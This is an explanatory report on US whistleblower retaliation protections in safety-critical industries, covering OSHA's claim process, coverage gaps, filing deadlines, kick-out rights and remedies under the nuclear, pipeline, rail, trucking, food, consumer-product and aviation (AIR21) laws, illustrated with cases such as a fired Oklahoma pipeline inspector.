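# Whistleblower Protection in Nuclear Power, Aviation and Other Safety-Critical Industries

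## How safety whistleblower laws work

Safety whistleblower laws forbid employers to retaliate against workers who report dangers or violations of safety rules. Retaliation includes firing, demotion and blacklisting, as well as threats and intimidation that don't change the worker's job or pay. In the United States, Congress has passed these laws one industry at a time, for nuclear plants, airlines, pipelines, railroads, trucking and others. It has assigned most claims to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor.

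In a typical case from April 2026, an inspector believed that a crew laying a natural gas pipeline at Watonga, Oklahoma, was ignoring federal regulations. The inspector used "stop work authority", a power to halt a job on the spot, and asked an independent testing company to check the problem. The inspector's employer, Legacy Energy and Distribution, later confirmed that the concern was valid. It then fired the inspector, saying the inspector had gone outside the chain of command and had not completed the probationary period. OSHA found that the firing violated the Pipeline Safety Improvement Act and ordered Legacy to reinstate the inspector and pay more than $35,000 in back wages, interest and damages (*Department of Labor finds New Mexico company wrongfully fired inspector*, 2026).

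Employers seldom name the report itself as the reason for a dismissal, so most of these cases turn on motive.

### Three jobs

OSHA's order gave the inspector a job and some money. The Department of Transportation, not OSHA, regulates pipeline safety, and OSHA announced nothing about the condition of the installation. The order also would not help other crews learn how the mistake happened. A system for handling safety reports can therefore serve three separate purposes: protecting the person who reports, dealing with the hazard, and learning from errors.

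Retaliation claims protect the whistleblower. Workers file them against their employer with the Labor Department and can win remedies such as reinstatement, back pay, damages and legal costs.

The agency that regulates the industry deals with the hazard. This is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for civilian nuclear plants and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for airlines and aircraft makers. Their staff investigate concerns and can make the company fix any hazard they confirm.

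Retaliation laws offer little protection to people who report their own mistakes. If a pilot admits to misreading an instruction, the airline can say it punished the mistake and not the admission. Learning from errors depends on such reports, because the person who made a mistake often knows the most about it. Aviation regulators have therefore built reporting programs on a principle called just culture, which protects people from punishment for honest errors they report, but not for gross negligence or wilful violations.

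One law rarely does all of this, partly because the officials involved have to answer different questions. An OSHA investigator handling a nuclear worker's retaliation claim has to find out why the employer acted. The rules protect a worker who reported an "alleged" violation, so the investigator can often finish without deciding whether the plant was unsafe. An NRC inspector does have to decide whether the plant was unsafe, but can do so without considering who lost a job.

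Protecting workers from retaliation and collecting safety reports also require different rules on confidentiality. OSHA sends the employer a copy of a retaliation complaint, because the employer cannot defend itself or rehire the worker without knowing who complained. The nuclear rules promise confidentiality to people who give OSHA information on that condition, but not to the complainant. A program that asks pilots to describe their own errors, by contrast, has to keep their names from anyone who might use them against the pilots. Timing differs too, since a worker can pursue a claim for years, while people living beside a badly laid gas line need it repaired sooner.

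Because retaliation claims and safety faults are handled separately, a worker can win a case and return to a plant with the same fault, or a regulator can have the fault repaired while the worker who found it stays unemployed. The agencies try to address this by sharing information. Under the nuclear and environmental rules, OSHA must send an unredacted copy of each complaint to the agency that administers the underlying safety law. The Department of Labor's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1998) with the NRC commits the two to coordinate on nuclear workers' cases, and OSHA's *Policy Documents* page lists similar agreements with the FAA and with the regulators of railroads, trucking and food.

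Ordinary workplace safety is the one field where a single agency, OSHA, both inspects workplaces and investigates retaliation, though different offices do the two jobs. Under a federal directive of March 2026, which Alaska OSH's *Whistleblower Complaint Intake Closure Procedures* (2026) reproduces in full, whistleblower staff may close a complaint that describes a hazard but no retaliation, and should forward it to the OSHA area office that handles inspections.

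### The path of a claim

Claims under most of these laws follow the same route, with some important variations. The nuclear rules are a good example. They appear in *Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints Under the Employee Protection Provisions* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

The worker starts by filing a complaint with OSHA, which requires no form and accepts complaints by phone and in any language. Somebody else may file on the worker's behalf. A nuclear worker has 180 days from the day the employer has both made the disputed decision and told the worker about it. If the employer never posted the required notice of these rights, the limit generally does not apply until the worker learns of them some other way. Other laws set shorter limits, such as 90 days for an airline mechanic and 30 days for a worker with a general workplace safety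 claim.

OSHA then screens the complaint. Its staff used to have to interview everyone who filed, but the March 2026 directive lets them close a complaint by letter, without an interview, if it is clear from the complaint itself that it falls outside OSHA's statutes, was filed too late, or does not allege retaliation. The worker then has 15 calendar days to respond with more information, and after that loses any right to contest the closure.

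If the complaint goes forward, OSHA notifies the employer, which has 20 days under the nuclear rules to send a written defense. Before a full investigation, the worker must also make a preliminary showing that the report contributed to the punishment. Each side sees what the other submits and may rebut it. The investigator is neutral and represents neither side, according to OSHA's *What to Expect During a Whistleblower Investigation*, and the parties may settle at any point with OSHA's approval.

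OSHA ends the investigation with a letter of findings. It either dismisses the complaint or concludes that there is reasonable cause to believe the employer retaliated, which is called a merit finding. A merit finding comes with an order for relief. The order is preliminary because either side may object and ask for a hearing, usually within 30 days. If nobody objects, the findings become final and no court can review them.

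The effect of an objection on the order varies by statute, and for a worker without a salary this may be the most important difference among them. Usually an objection suspends every remedy except reinstatement, according to the flow chart *Retaliation Claims Roadmap*. The pipeline law follows that rule, so a company in Legacy's position has to take the inspector back while it contests the case. Under the nuclear rules, an objection from the employer suspends the whole order, including reinstatement.

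The hearing takes place before an administrative law judge (ALJ), a Labor Department judge who hears the evidence afresh and need not defer to OSHA's conclusion. A worker whose complaint OSHA dismissed therefore gets another chance, but one who won at OSHA has to win again, generally without the agency's help. OSHA may join the case or file a brief but doesn't have to. The judge cannot send a case back to OSHA for further investigation, even if the original investigation was inadequate.

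Under the nuclear law, a worker who wins before the administrative law judge (ALJ) gets the job back at that point, even if the employer appeals, but must wait for the final order to receive compensatory damages. Congress added the reinstatement rule in 1992. The Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act* (1992) traces it to Carolyn Larry's claim against Detroit Edison. An ALJ decided her case in October 1986, but ALJs could then only recommend an outcome to the Secretary of Labor, who did not order relief until June 1991. Larry's congressman, Representative Ford, cited her wait on the House floor.

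Either side can petition the Administrative Review Board (ARB), which decides appeals on behalf of the Secretary of Labor, to review the administrative law judge's decision. In nuclear cases the petition is due within 10 business days, and the board has 30 days to decide whether to take the case. It accepts the judge's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them. The Secretary may also review a case personally. After that, the losing side has 60 days to appeal to the federal court of appeals for the region where the retaliation allegedly happened or where the worker lived at the time.

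The whole process, from the first complaint to the ARB's decision, is supposed to take 90 days, but the rules' own time limits make that close to impossible. OSHA has 30 days to issue findings, the parties have 30 more to object, and they then have about two weeks to petition the ARB, which has another 30 days to accept the petition. These steps add up to more than 100 days, not counting the hearing or the time the ARB needs to read the briefs.

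Congress addressed delays with a provision known as the kick-out. If the Labor Department has not issued a final order within a set time, the worker may take the claim to federal district court, which considers it from the beginning. A nuclear worker can do so after one year, on 15 days' notice, provided that the worker did not cause the delay in bad faith. In several other industries the wait is 210 days. Aviation has no kick-out, so an airline worker must wait for the Labor Department's decision, however long it takes.

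Claims under the Occupational Safety and Health Act (OSH Act), the general workplace safety law, follow this process only until OSHA issues its findings, and no administrative law judge hears them. A worker whose complaint OSHA dismisses can ask the agency's national office to review the decision. If OSHA finds merit and the employer will not settle, the worker can get a remedy only if the Labor Department chooses to sue in district court, however strong the case is.

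### How the laws accumulated

President Nixon signed the OSH Act, which bans retaliation in section 11(c), on December 29, 1970. Coal miners had won similar protection in a separate law a year earlier. Congress modeled the anti-retaliation clauses in the clean air and clean water acts on the coal provision and federal labor law. In 1978, it extended nearly the same text to the nuclear industry in a new section of the Energy Reorganization Act.

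In a short explanation reprinted in the Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act*, the Senate committee justified the protections mainly as a way to enforce the Atomic Energy Act. It reasoned that workers and union officials could help make sure that employers obeyed the law, but that people who testified or gave information against an employer might suffer for it and so needed protection. The committee also considered fairness to the individual, but mostly as a means of keeping the information coming.

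The committee also worried about abuse. It expected the cost of the proceedings to deter frivolous claims, since workers would bear it unless they proved a violation. It denied protection to anyone who deliberately broke a safety requirement without direction from the employer, and the rules still contain a version of that exclusion.

Congress has strengthened the nuclear provision twice. The 1992 amendments made clear that reports to one's own employer are protected, extended coverage to contractors at the Department of Energy's nuclear sites, and raised the filing limit from 30 days to 180. They also made it harder for an employer to justify a firing. Amendments in 2005 allowed workers to take a claim to federal court if the Labor Department had not issued a final decision within a year, and OSHA reissued its rules for these claims in *Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints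 Under the Employee Protection Provisions* (2007).

OSHA began investigating nuclear whistleblower claims in 1997, when it also took over claims under six environmental laws, according to OSHA's *50 Years of Protecting Workers from Retaliation*. It was already handling trucking claims under a law signed on January 6, 1983. The aviation law of April 2000, known as AIR21, was the twelfth whistleblower law assigned to OSHA. OSHA listed 21 such laws by 2012 and has 25 in 2026, including securities, tax and antitrust laws that have little to do with physical danger.

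The table lists the main safety laws in order, with the terms that most affect a claim. Most of these terms come from OSHA's *Whistleblower Statutes Summary Chart* (2024).

| Law and field | Year | Days to file | Does OSHA's reinstatement order survive an objection? | Kick-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSH Act, section 11(c): workplace safety | 1970 | 30 | No ALJ stage; the Labor Department must sue | None |
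| Energy Reorganization Act: nuclear | 1978 | 180 | No | After 365 days |
| Surface Transportation Assistance Act: trucking | 1982 | 180 | Yes | After 210 days |
| AIR21: aviation | 2000 | 90 | Yes | None |
| Pipeline Safety Improvement Act | 2002 | 180 | Yes | After 210 days |
| Federal Railroad Safety Act, as amended | 2007 | 180 | Yes | After 210 days |
| Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act | 2008 | 180 | Yes | After 210 days, or within 90 days of OSHA's findings |
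| Food Safety Modernization Act | 2011 | 180 | Yes | After 210 days, or within 90 days of OSHA's findings |

The differences among these laws follow no obvious principle. Nuclear workers, whose industry could perhaps have the worst accident, wait longest for reinstatement, and the airline law has the shortest filing period of any industry-specific law in the table. The most likely explanation is the laws' age and accidents of drafting. From 2007 on, Congress settled on a nearly standard package of a 180-day filing period, immediate reinstatement and a kick-out to federal court after 210 days, but it has never brought the nuclear and aviation laws fully into line. Congress also has not passed a general whistleblower law for dangerous work. Workers whose industry has no statute of its own can still use the OSH Act, but it covers reports about workplace safety and may not cover reports about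 a product or process that endangers only the public.

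## Deciding which workers the law covers

A retaliation claim can fail before anyone examines the worker's report or the employer's motive, because the statute doesn't cover the employer or the worker filed too late. Even a covered, timely claim may not be worth bringing if the remedy is small or takes years to arrive. Congress has set different rules on these points for each industry. The nuclear law has the most detailed list of employers, and Congress has had to lengthen it twice.

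### Nuclear employers and their contractors

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act protects nuclear workers, and OSHA's *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)* page has the current text. Until 1992 the section named companies that held an NRC license, companies that had applied for one, and the contractors and subcontractors of both. That year Congress added companies licensed by an "Agreement State", a state that has taken over some of the NRC's licensing. The NRC had agreements with 39 states in July 2021, according to OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Energy Reorganization Act (ERA) Whistleblower Protection Provision*.

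Because the list of covered employers is based on licenses, it extends well beyond power stations. In 2021 the NRC regulated 93 commercial power reactors and about 2,200 hospitals, universities, manufacturers and others with licenses to use nuclear materials. A pharmacy that prepares radioactive drugs under a state license is a covered employer, as is a cancer research center that works with radiological materials.

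The contractor clause also extends the law to companies that may never handle anything radioactive, such as a security firm that guards a power plant or a factory that makes specialized parts for one. Guards and machinists can spot dangers that the plant's own staff would miss. If the law covered only the license holder, these workers would be unprotected, and the license holder would have a reason to give its riskiest jobs to outside firms.

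Before 1992, the largest gap in coverage was at the nuclear weapons sites, which the Department of Energy (DOE) owns but pays private companies to run and clean up. In 1991 a federal judge dismissed a claim by a former contractor employee at the Hanford site in Washington State, ruling that Congress had deliberately left such contractors out of the law. Congress added them in 1992. The Office of Administrative Law Judges' *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act, 42 U.S.C. § 5851* (1992) records that Representative Wyden cited the Hanford ruling as the reason, and that a news report estimated that tens of thousands of workers gained protection.

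The new clause has two limits. It applies only to contractors that DOE "indemnifies", meaning that the department has agreed to bear their liability for a nuclear accident. It also excludes contractors in the naval propulsion program, which is responsible for the reactors in Navy ships. OSHA reads a 2020 ARB decision to mean that a subcontractor that decontaminates old naval reactor facilities for the program's contractors is not a covered employer either. On that reading, its workers have no claim under section 211, though they may do much the same job as a cleanup crew at Hanford, with much the same hazards.

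The list also omits companies that are designing a reactor but have not yet applied for a license, unless they qualify in some other way, for example as DOE contractors. Their engineers may be making the decisions that matter most for safety.

Section 211 does not define "employee". The ARB has read the word to include former employees, job applicants, and people whose employment a covered employer could affect. This sometimes lets a worker bring a claim against a company that doesn't employ them but substantially controls their daily work. For example, if a utility directs the daily work of a contractor's welders and has one removed for raising a concern, that welder may have a claim against the utility.

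### Claims against the government

In 2005 Congress added the NRC, the DOE and the NRC's contractors to the list of covered employers. This gave NRC inspectors the same protection as reactor operators on paper, but very little in practice, because Congress did not give up the government's sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can bring a claim against the federal government without its consent. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit applied that rule in *Peck v. Department of Labor* (2021).

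OSHA now instructs its investigators to dismiss any section 211 complaint against the NRC, DOE or the Veterans Administration, whose hospitals may hold NRC licenses. The investigators may suggest that the worker try the agency's inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, which handles complaints of retaliation against federal employees.

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that runs nuclear plants, is the exception because the statute that created it allows others to sue it in its own name. The ARB held in 2014 that this provision was sufficient consent to section 211 claims. A mechanic at a TVA reactor can therefore bring a claim, although the NRC inspector who checks the mechanic's work cannot. *Whistleblower Protection for Nuclear Industry Workers*, a 2018 OSHA fact sheet, lists TVA among the covered employers but not the NRC or DOE. A law meant to cover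 a public agency has to include the agency's consent to be sued as well as its name.

### Workers who cause the violation

Section 211 does not protect workers who deliberately cause a violation without direction from their employer. Without this exclusion, a technician could falsify a record, report the falsification, and then claim that any discipline was retaliation.

The exclusion could also deter the people who know most about a violation from reporting it, since some of them took part in it. According to OSHA, three features of the rule limit that effect. The employer has to raise the exclusion as a defense, so the worker doesn't need to disprove it at the outset. The employer must also show that the worker knew the conduct was illegal or recklessly ignored the possibility, so an honest mistake doesn't forfeit protection. Finally, the employer's direction can be implied. A worker who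 skipped a test because a supervisor made clear that it should not delay the schedule would have a good argument for keeping the law's protection, even if the supervisor never gave an order.

The pipeline, food and consumer-product laws contain similar exclusions. The rail and trucking laws do not, although the rail law's main clause protects only a "lawful, good faith act".

### Six laws compared

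The table compares the nuclear law with five others. Its terms come from the current text of the statutes, as given on OSHA's *Federal Railroad Safety Act (FRSA)*, *Surface Transportation Assistance Act (STAA)*, *Pipeline Safety Improvement (PSIA)* and *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act (CPSIA)* pages and, for food, in govinfo's *Employee protections*, a copy of the official US Code.

| Law | Covered employers | Days to file | Kick-out to federal court | Punitive damages |
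|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear (section 211) | License holders and applicants; their contractors and subcontractors; NRC contractors; most DOE contractors; the NRC and DOE in name | 180 | After 1 year | None, unless the employer disobeys an order and the Labor Department sues |
| Rail (FRSA) | Railroads in interstate or foreign commerce; their contractors and subcontractors; their officers and employees | 180 | After 210 days | Up to $250,000 |
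| Trucking (STAA) | Any "person" who retaliates against a driver, mechanic, freight handler or other worker who directly affects truck safety | 180 | After 210 days | Up to $250,000 |
| Pipeline (PSIA) | Owners and operators of pipeline facilities; their contractors and subcontractors | 180 | After 210 days | None |
| Food (FSMA) | Companies that make, process, pack, transport, distribute, receive, hold or import food | 180 | After 210 days, or within 90 days of a written determination | None |
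| Consumer products (CPSIA) | Manufacturers, private labelers, distributors and retailers | 180 | After 210 days, or within 90 days of a written determination | None |

The filing deadline is the one term on which all six agree. The employers they cover differ most.

### Who counts outside the nuclear industry

The case of the pipeline inspector whom Legacy Energy and Distribution fired shows that a worker's protection can depend on a contractor clause. OSHA described Legacy as an inspection company based in New Mexico. The pipeline law covers an inspection company that neither owns nor operates a pipeline only as a contractor or subcontractor. If Congress had covered only owners and operators, an inspector at such a company could have halted a faulty installation and had no claim under that law if fired for it.

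Inspectors are also more exposed to retaliation than most employees, because their employer depends on a client for its income and a stopped job costs the client money. Legacy gave the inspector's unfinished probation as one reason for the firing, but the pipeline law sets no minimum length of service. The order may not have ended the case, since the law gives either side 60 days to object and ask for a hearing.

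The rail law also covers contractors, but not all of its protections clearly apply to their workers. Its main clause forbids railroads and their contractors to punish workers who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of federal rail safety rules. A second clause protects workers who report a dangerous condition, whether or not it breaks a rule, or who refuse to work in one. That clause binds railroads, their officers and their employees, but does not mention contractors. For example, a contractor's worker replacing track might warn that the ground beneath it is shifting. The main clause applies if the worker reasonably believes that the condition violates a federal rule. If no rule covers the condition, the second clause would protect a railroad employee who gave the same warning, but may not protect the contractor's worker.

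The second clause also treats railroads' own security staff differently, protecting them when they report a hazard but not when they refuse to work near one.

The trucking law, by contrast, defines covered workers by their role and their effect on safety, and says little about employers. The definition includes independent contractors while they are driving a commercial vehicle, which matters because many truck drivers are self-employed and own their trucks. The other five statutes have no such provision, so a company they cover could argue that a freelance inspector or engineer is not an "employee". However, the trucking law excludes anyone who works for federal, state or local government, so it protects a driver for a private waste company but not one who drives the same kind of truck for the city.

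The food and consumer-product laws have no contractor clause. The gap matters less under the food law, which covers such a broad list of activities that many outside firms qualify directly. A trucking company that carries produce qualifies because it transports food, and a warehouse because it holds food. But a cleaning company that disinfects a meat plant, or a laboratory that tests the plant's samples, neither transports nor holds food.

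The gap is wider for consumer products. The law covers manufacturers, labelers, distributors and retailers, but not an independent laboratory that a toy company hires to test its paint for lead. OSHA's regulations narrow the gap. According to the agency's *CPSIA Desk Aid*, they count importers as manufacturers and define employees to include people whose employment a covered company could affect. If the toy company pressed the laboratory to dismiss a chemist, the chemist could therefore probably bring a claim against the toy company. If the laboratory dismissed the chemist on its own initiative to keep a good customer happy, the law doesn't seem to provide a claim against anyone.

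Workers may also need protection after they leave a job, because a former employer can still hurt them, for instance by giving a bad reference or calling the next employer. In the nuclear and consumer-product fields, protection for former employees rests on interpretation by the ARB and in OSHA's regulations. For pipelines, Congress wrote "current or former employee" into the statute itself, in section 116 of an act reproduced in the Department of Labor's *Consolidated Appropriations Act 2021 PSIA Revisions*, so coverage does not depend on interpretation.

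### Deadlines

A 180-day limit on filing a complaint starts when the employer announces the decision, so much of the time can pass before the decision takes effect. Suppose a company tells an engineer on March 1 that her job will end on June 30. Under a 30-day limit, her right to complain would expire on March 31, while she was still working there and perhaps still hoping to change her manager's mind. Under a 180-day limit, she would have until August 28.

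Some nuclear workers who missed the old 30-day deadline argued that nobody had properly told them about their rights, but this argument rarely succeeded. The Office of Administrative Law Judges cites two examples. In *Rose v. Dole* (1991), a worker pointed out that the NRC had since improved the notices that employers had to display, but the Sixth Circuit refused to treat the improvement as an admission that the old notices were inadequate. In *Harrison v. Stone & Webster* (1992), the Secretary of Labor held that failing to read a posted notice did not entitle a worker to more time. Neither ruling addressed whether the employer had retaliated.

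The 1992 amendments lengthened the time limit for filing claims and required employers to post the text of the law prominently. The longer limit applied only to claims filed on or after October 24, 1992, the day the amendments became law.

Some nuclear workers still have only 30 days to file a retaliation claim, because section 211 deals with nuclear safety and ordinary workplace hazards normally come under the OSH Act. DOE has adopted OSHA's workplace standards as its own rules, but the NRC has not, so the same complaint can fall under either law. OSHA gives the example of an employee who complains about electrical cords trailing across an office floor. At a national laboratory that a contractor runs for DOE, a retaliation claim over the complaint belongs under section 211, with 180 days to file and a hearing before an ALJ. At a medical research center with an NRC license, the claim belongs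 under the OSH Act, with 30 days to file and no ALJ hearing. An employee there could miss the deadline by assuming that all staff at nuclear sites have 180 days.

When an employer retaliates gradually, it is harder to determine when the time limit for a complaint begins. An employer may reassign someone in January, deny a promotion in April and force a resignation in November. Each step can be a separate act of retaliation with its own deadline. A worker who waits can still complain about the resignation, but may have lost the claim over the reassignment. Six months is probably long enough for someone who has already consulted a lawyer, but many people first try to settle the matter inside the company, and the statutes do not extend the deadline while they do.

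### The way into federal court

Workers must usually wait 210 days before they can take a case to federal court (the "kick-out"), a period that appears to come from the Labor Department's time limits. Under the trucking, food and consumer-product laws, the department has 60 days to investigate, the parties have 30 days to object, and the department has 120 days after the hearing to issue a final order. The pipeline law allows 60, 60 and 90 days for the same steps. Both sets add up to 210 days, so the wait ends at about the point when the department would finish if it met every limit and the hearing took no time.

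Nuclear workers are worse off because they must wait a full year before they can go to court. An employer's objection suspends OSHA's order in the meantime, so a worker with a strong case can go the whole year without the job or the back pay.

Delay can defeat a sound claim. The worker's savings run out, witnesses move on, and a career in a small industry is hard to restart after a long absence. The employer knows this and can offer a low settlement. Without a kick-out, the worker can only keep waiting, as Carolyn Larry did in her case against Detroit Edison.

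Pipeline workers had no "kick-out" right either, meaning they could not take a complaint to federal court when the Department of Labor was late in deciding it. The 2021 appropriations act, whose text the department reprints, gave them that right about 18 years after the pipeline law took effect.

Five of the six laws let either side demand a jury in district court. Section 211 has no such provision. Moving a case to district court, known as a kick-out, doesn't make it easier to prove, because the court applies the same burdens of proof. Federal litigation is also expensive, so a kick-out is most useful to workers who can find a lawyer willing to take the case. Workers without a lawyer may still benefit indirectly, since an employer has less to gain from delay if the worker could move the case to court.

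Under the second route in the food and consumer-product laws, someone whose complaint OSHA dismisses after two months can go straight to a jury instead of starting again before an administrative law judge.

A current lawsuit involves some of the same rules. Smiley (2026) reported in Law360 on September 16, 2026, that a longtime employee of the Fermi 2 nuclear plant had sued DTE Electric in federal court in Michigan, claiming retaliation. He alleges that the company forced him out because he reported discrepancies in safety data to upper management and human resources. DTE may have a different account of why he left. DTE, formerly Detroit Edison, was also the employer in Larry's case.

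Section 211 should cover an employee of a commercial reactor's operator, because the operator needs an NRC license and the law has expressly protected reports to one's own employer since 1992. The filing deadline and waiting period are more likely obstacles. To bring a section 211 claim in court, a worker must first file with the Labor Department within 180 days of the contested decision and then wait at least a year. State law may offer a way around the wait. The Supreme Court held in *English v. General Electric* (1990) that section 211 does not block retaliation claims under state law, and in 1992 Congress added a paragraph that preserves them. A worker can generally take those claims to court without going to OSHA first.

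### What a worker can win

All six laws provide for reinstatement, back pay and legal costs. They also provide for compensatory damages for losses such as emotional distress. These damages are part of the standard remedy under five of the laws, but the nuclear law leaves them to the Labor Department's discretion.

These payments are meant to return the worker to the position they would have been in without the retaliation. They cost the employer little more than the wages it would have paid anyway plus two sets of legal fees. If most workers who suffer retaliation never file, or settle for less, a company can lose an occasional case and still profit from retaliating. Firing the pipeline inspector cost Legacy a little over $35,000, and the pipeline law did not let OSHA add a penalty.

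Punitive damages are meant to deter retaliation, and only the rail and trucking laws allow them in an ordinary case. Metro-North, a commuter railroad in the New York area, had to pay the maximum of $250,000 after it punished a coach cleaner who reported an injury at work. According to OSHA's account, quoted in Zuckerman Law's *OSHA Awards $250,000 in Punitive Damages in FRSA Whistleblower Retaliation Case*, a supervisor told the cleaner on the drive to the hospital that the company wrote up injured employees and did not consider them for promotion. The railroad brought disciplinary charges soon afterwards. Back pay would have been a weak deterrent, because a worker who faces a disciplinary charge but keeps the job may lose little or no pay.

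The $250,000 cap is about seven times what Legacy owed, enough to hurt a small trucking firm. A large railroad could treat it as a routine expense, and neither statute adjusts it for inflation. Under the nuclear law, the equivalent, "exemplary damages", is available only when the Labor Department takes an employer to court for disobeying a final order. A nuclear company that retaliates, loses and pays promptly faces no punitive damages under section 211. It may face them under some states' laws, which is one reason the 1992 paragraph on state claims matters. Railroad workers have less freedom to combine claims because the rail law bars them from seeking protection under both it and another law for the same act by the railroad.

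Some employers require new employees to agree that a private arbitrator will decide any future dispute, which would keep a retaliation claim away from both the Labor Department and a jury. The pipeline law makes such agreements invalid for retaliation claims. The rail, trucking and food laws don't mention arbitration, but they forbid any agreement that waives the worker's rights. The nuclear and consumer-product laws have neither provision, so employers in those industries can more easily argue that the arbitration agreement still applies.

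The penalties for frivolous or bad-faith complaints are small by comparison. Under the pipeline, food and consumer-product laws, the worker may have to pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees. A larger penalty might deter more baseless complaints, but it would also discourage workers with good claims, since few can be sure at the start what the evidence will show about their employer's motives.

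## Extending cover from airlines to aircraft factories

Section 519 of AIR21, a 2000 law whose full name is the *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*, forbade any "air carrier or contractor or subcontractor of an air carrier" to punish employees who reported safety violations. It did not mention the companies that design and build aircraft until December 2020, when Congress added them after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

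### The gap in the 2000 law

The original text of AIR21 suited cases like that of Hirst, a pilot at Southeast Airlines. Hirst called the dispatcher to ask why the maximum weight of his aircraft had gone up from 105,000 to 108,000 pounds. A captain assured him that the new figure was correct. Hirst asked for written confirmation, but the captain told him to fly anyway, and the airline fired him when he refused. An administrative law judge ruled in 2004 that the firing violated AIR21, according to a Department of Labor digest of rulings (2021).

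The judge explained that pilots needed the law because managers want flights to leave on time, and a defect that a pilot writes down may have to be fixed first. A 1996 law also required airlines to pass a former pilot's records to the next airline that considered hiring them, so one hostile entry could end a career.

Factory workers had a harder time getting protection than airline workers. An older OSHA fact sheet in the Teamsters' *Whistleblower Protection for Employees in the Aviation Industry* defined an "air carrier" as a US citizen or company that provided air transportation. Boeing builds airplanes but doesn't fly passengers, so to be covered, its employees had to argue that it was an airline's contractor.

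That argument could work for parts makers. In one case, a company that made parts under an FAA approval counted as a contractor because the FAA regulated it closely and the airlines' safety depended on the company following the rules. An ALJ granted relief to a worker at Birken Manufacturing in December 2008, and the ARB awarded attorney's fees in 2010.

In 2015 it was still unclear whether the law covered makers of whole aircraft. An employee named Sobhani claimed that Bombardier, a Canadian manufacturer, had fired him for reporting flight-safety problems on an aircraft tested in Wichita, Kansas. OSHA dismissed the claim because Bombardier was not an air carrier. An ALJ let it proceed, and Bombardier sued in federal court to stop the case. The court told the company to finish the Labor Department's process first. The two sides settled in October 2016, before a final ruling on whether the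 law covered Bombardier.

The result made little sense as safety policy. An airline mechanic who reported metal shavings under a cabin floor was clearly protected, but a quality manager who reported seeing them fall there during assembly might first have had to show that the manufacturer's contracts brought it under the law.

### What the 2020 amendment changed

Section 118 of the *Aircraft Certification Safety and Accountability Act* replaced the list of covered employers. The current text, on OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century* page, applies to companies that hold certain FAA certificates and to their contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. These certificates authorize airline operations, aircraft designs, major design changes, the production of aircraft to an approved design, and the flight of individual aircraft. Boeing is now a covered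 employer in its own right.

The amendment also widened the subject of a protected report from "air carrier safety" to "aviation safety". The table shows how the changes affect different workers.

| Worker | 2000 text | Current text |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilot or mechanic | Covered | Covered |
| Mechanic at a repair station that works for airlines | Covered through the contractor clause | Covered through the contractor clause |
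| Engineer or inspector at an aircraft maker | Disputed | Covered |
| Machinist at an aircraft maker's supplier | Only if the supplier was also an airline's contractor or subcontractor | Covered |
| Engineer at a start-up designing its first aircraft | Probably not covered | Probably not covered until the company holds a certificate |
| Worker based at a factory abroad | Usually not covered | Usually not covered, but the law is unsettled |
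| FAA inspector | Not covered | Not covered; other rules apply |

The start-up is in much the same position as a reactor designer that has not yet applied for a license, because AIR21 coverage depends on a certificate that the FAA issues later.

The reach of the supplier clause is also unclear. According to OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform* (revised April 2026), no statute, regulation or court decision defines "supplier". OSHA believes that contractors and subcontractors must do safety-sensitive work to be covered, but it states no such test for suppliers. Read literally, the law could cover a company that sells office chairs to Boeing. However, a mill that sells titanium to a parts maker does not directly supply a certificate holder, so its workers may have to show that the mill is a subcontractor.

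The drafters also seem to have missed a cross-reference. Like the nuclear law, AIR21 denies protection to workers who deliberately cause a violation without the employer's direction. That exclusion lists the employees of certificate holders, contractors and subcontractors, but not those of suppliers.

Workers may not learn about the supplier clause from the FAA. The FAA's *AIR21 Whistleblower Protection Program* page says the program covers "only" employees of US airlines and manufacturers and of their contractors and subcontractors. A machinist at a small supplier could reasonably conclude that the law does not protect them.

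Foreign factories remain the largest gap, since so much of the aircraft supply chain lies outside the United States. In *Shi v. Moog* (2019), a worker in China complained about counterfeit parts that went into aircraft built in the United States. The ARB held that AIR21 coverage depends on where the employee mainly works, even if the unsafe parts or the decision to fire the worker can be traced to the United States. In 2013, an ALJ had taken the opposite approach and let a Delta mechanic in Paris proceed, reasoning that the law's purpose was to protect the American aviation system.

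The ARB's ruling carries more authority, but the ALJ's reasoning fits a safety law better, because a counterfeit part is just as dangerous no matter where the person who noticed it works. OSHA now calls this an evolving area and tells its investigators not to assume that a worker abroad is unprotected.

### Filing a claim and notifying the FAA

An aviation worker has 90 days to file a complaint with OSHA, half the time nuclear and pipeline workers have, and OSHA extends the deadline only in limited circumstances.

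Some workers have two deadlines for what feels like one complaint. The desk aid describes an air ambulance crew who had to use a moldy bunkhouse at an airport. They told their employer that the mold was making them ill and they might be too sick and tired to fly safely. The company gave them written warnings, and they filed a retaliation complaint. Their report that they might be unfit to fly falls under AIR21, while their complaint about the mold falls under the OSH Act, which has a 30-day filing limit. A crew member who filed on day 60 could pursue only the AIR21 claim.

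The Labor Department must notify the FAA of each complaint, including its allegations and the substance of the evidence. OSHA also sends the FAA its findings when it finishes investigating. This lets the FAA look into the safety problem regardless of the outcome of the retaliation claim. For example, the FAA investigated the parts that Shi reported, although Shi had no retaliation claim.

AIR21 requires the notice, but it sets no deadline for the FAA to investigate the hazard and does not entitle the worker to hear the result. A retaliation complaint may therefore not get the aircraft fixed, and a worker who mainly wants that can also report the hazard directly to an FAA inspector or the agency's safety hotline.

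For retaliation complaints, AIR21 gives the Labor Department the same deadlines as the trucking law, starting with 60 days for OSHA's investigation. If a case goes to a hearing, OSHA's file does not automatically become evidence, so a worker who has waited years for OSHA's finding may have to assemble the case again.

### No kick-out and no punitive damages

AIR21 has no kick-out provision, so a worker can't move a stalled claim to court and never gets a jury. The statute does allow a mandamus action, in which a court orders officials to carry out a duty that leaves them no discretion. At best, the court might order the department to decide the claim, but it would not decide the claim itself.

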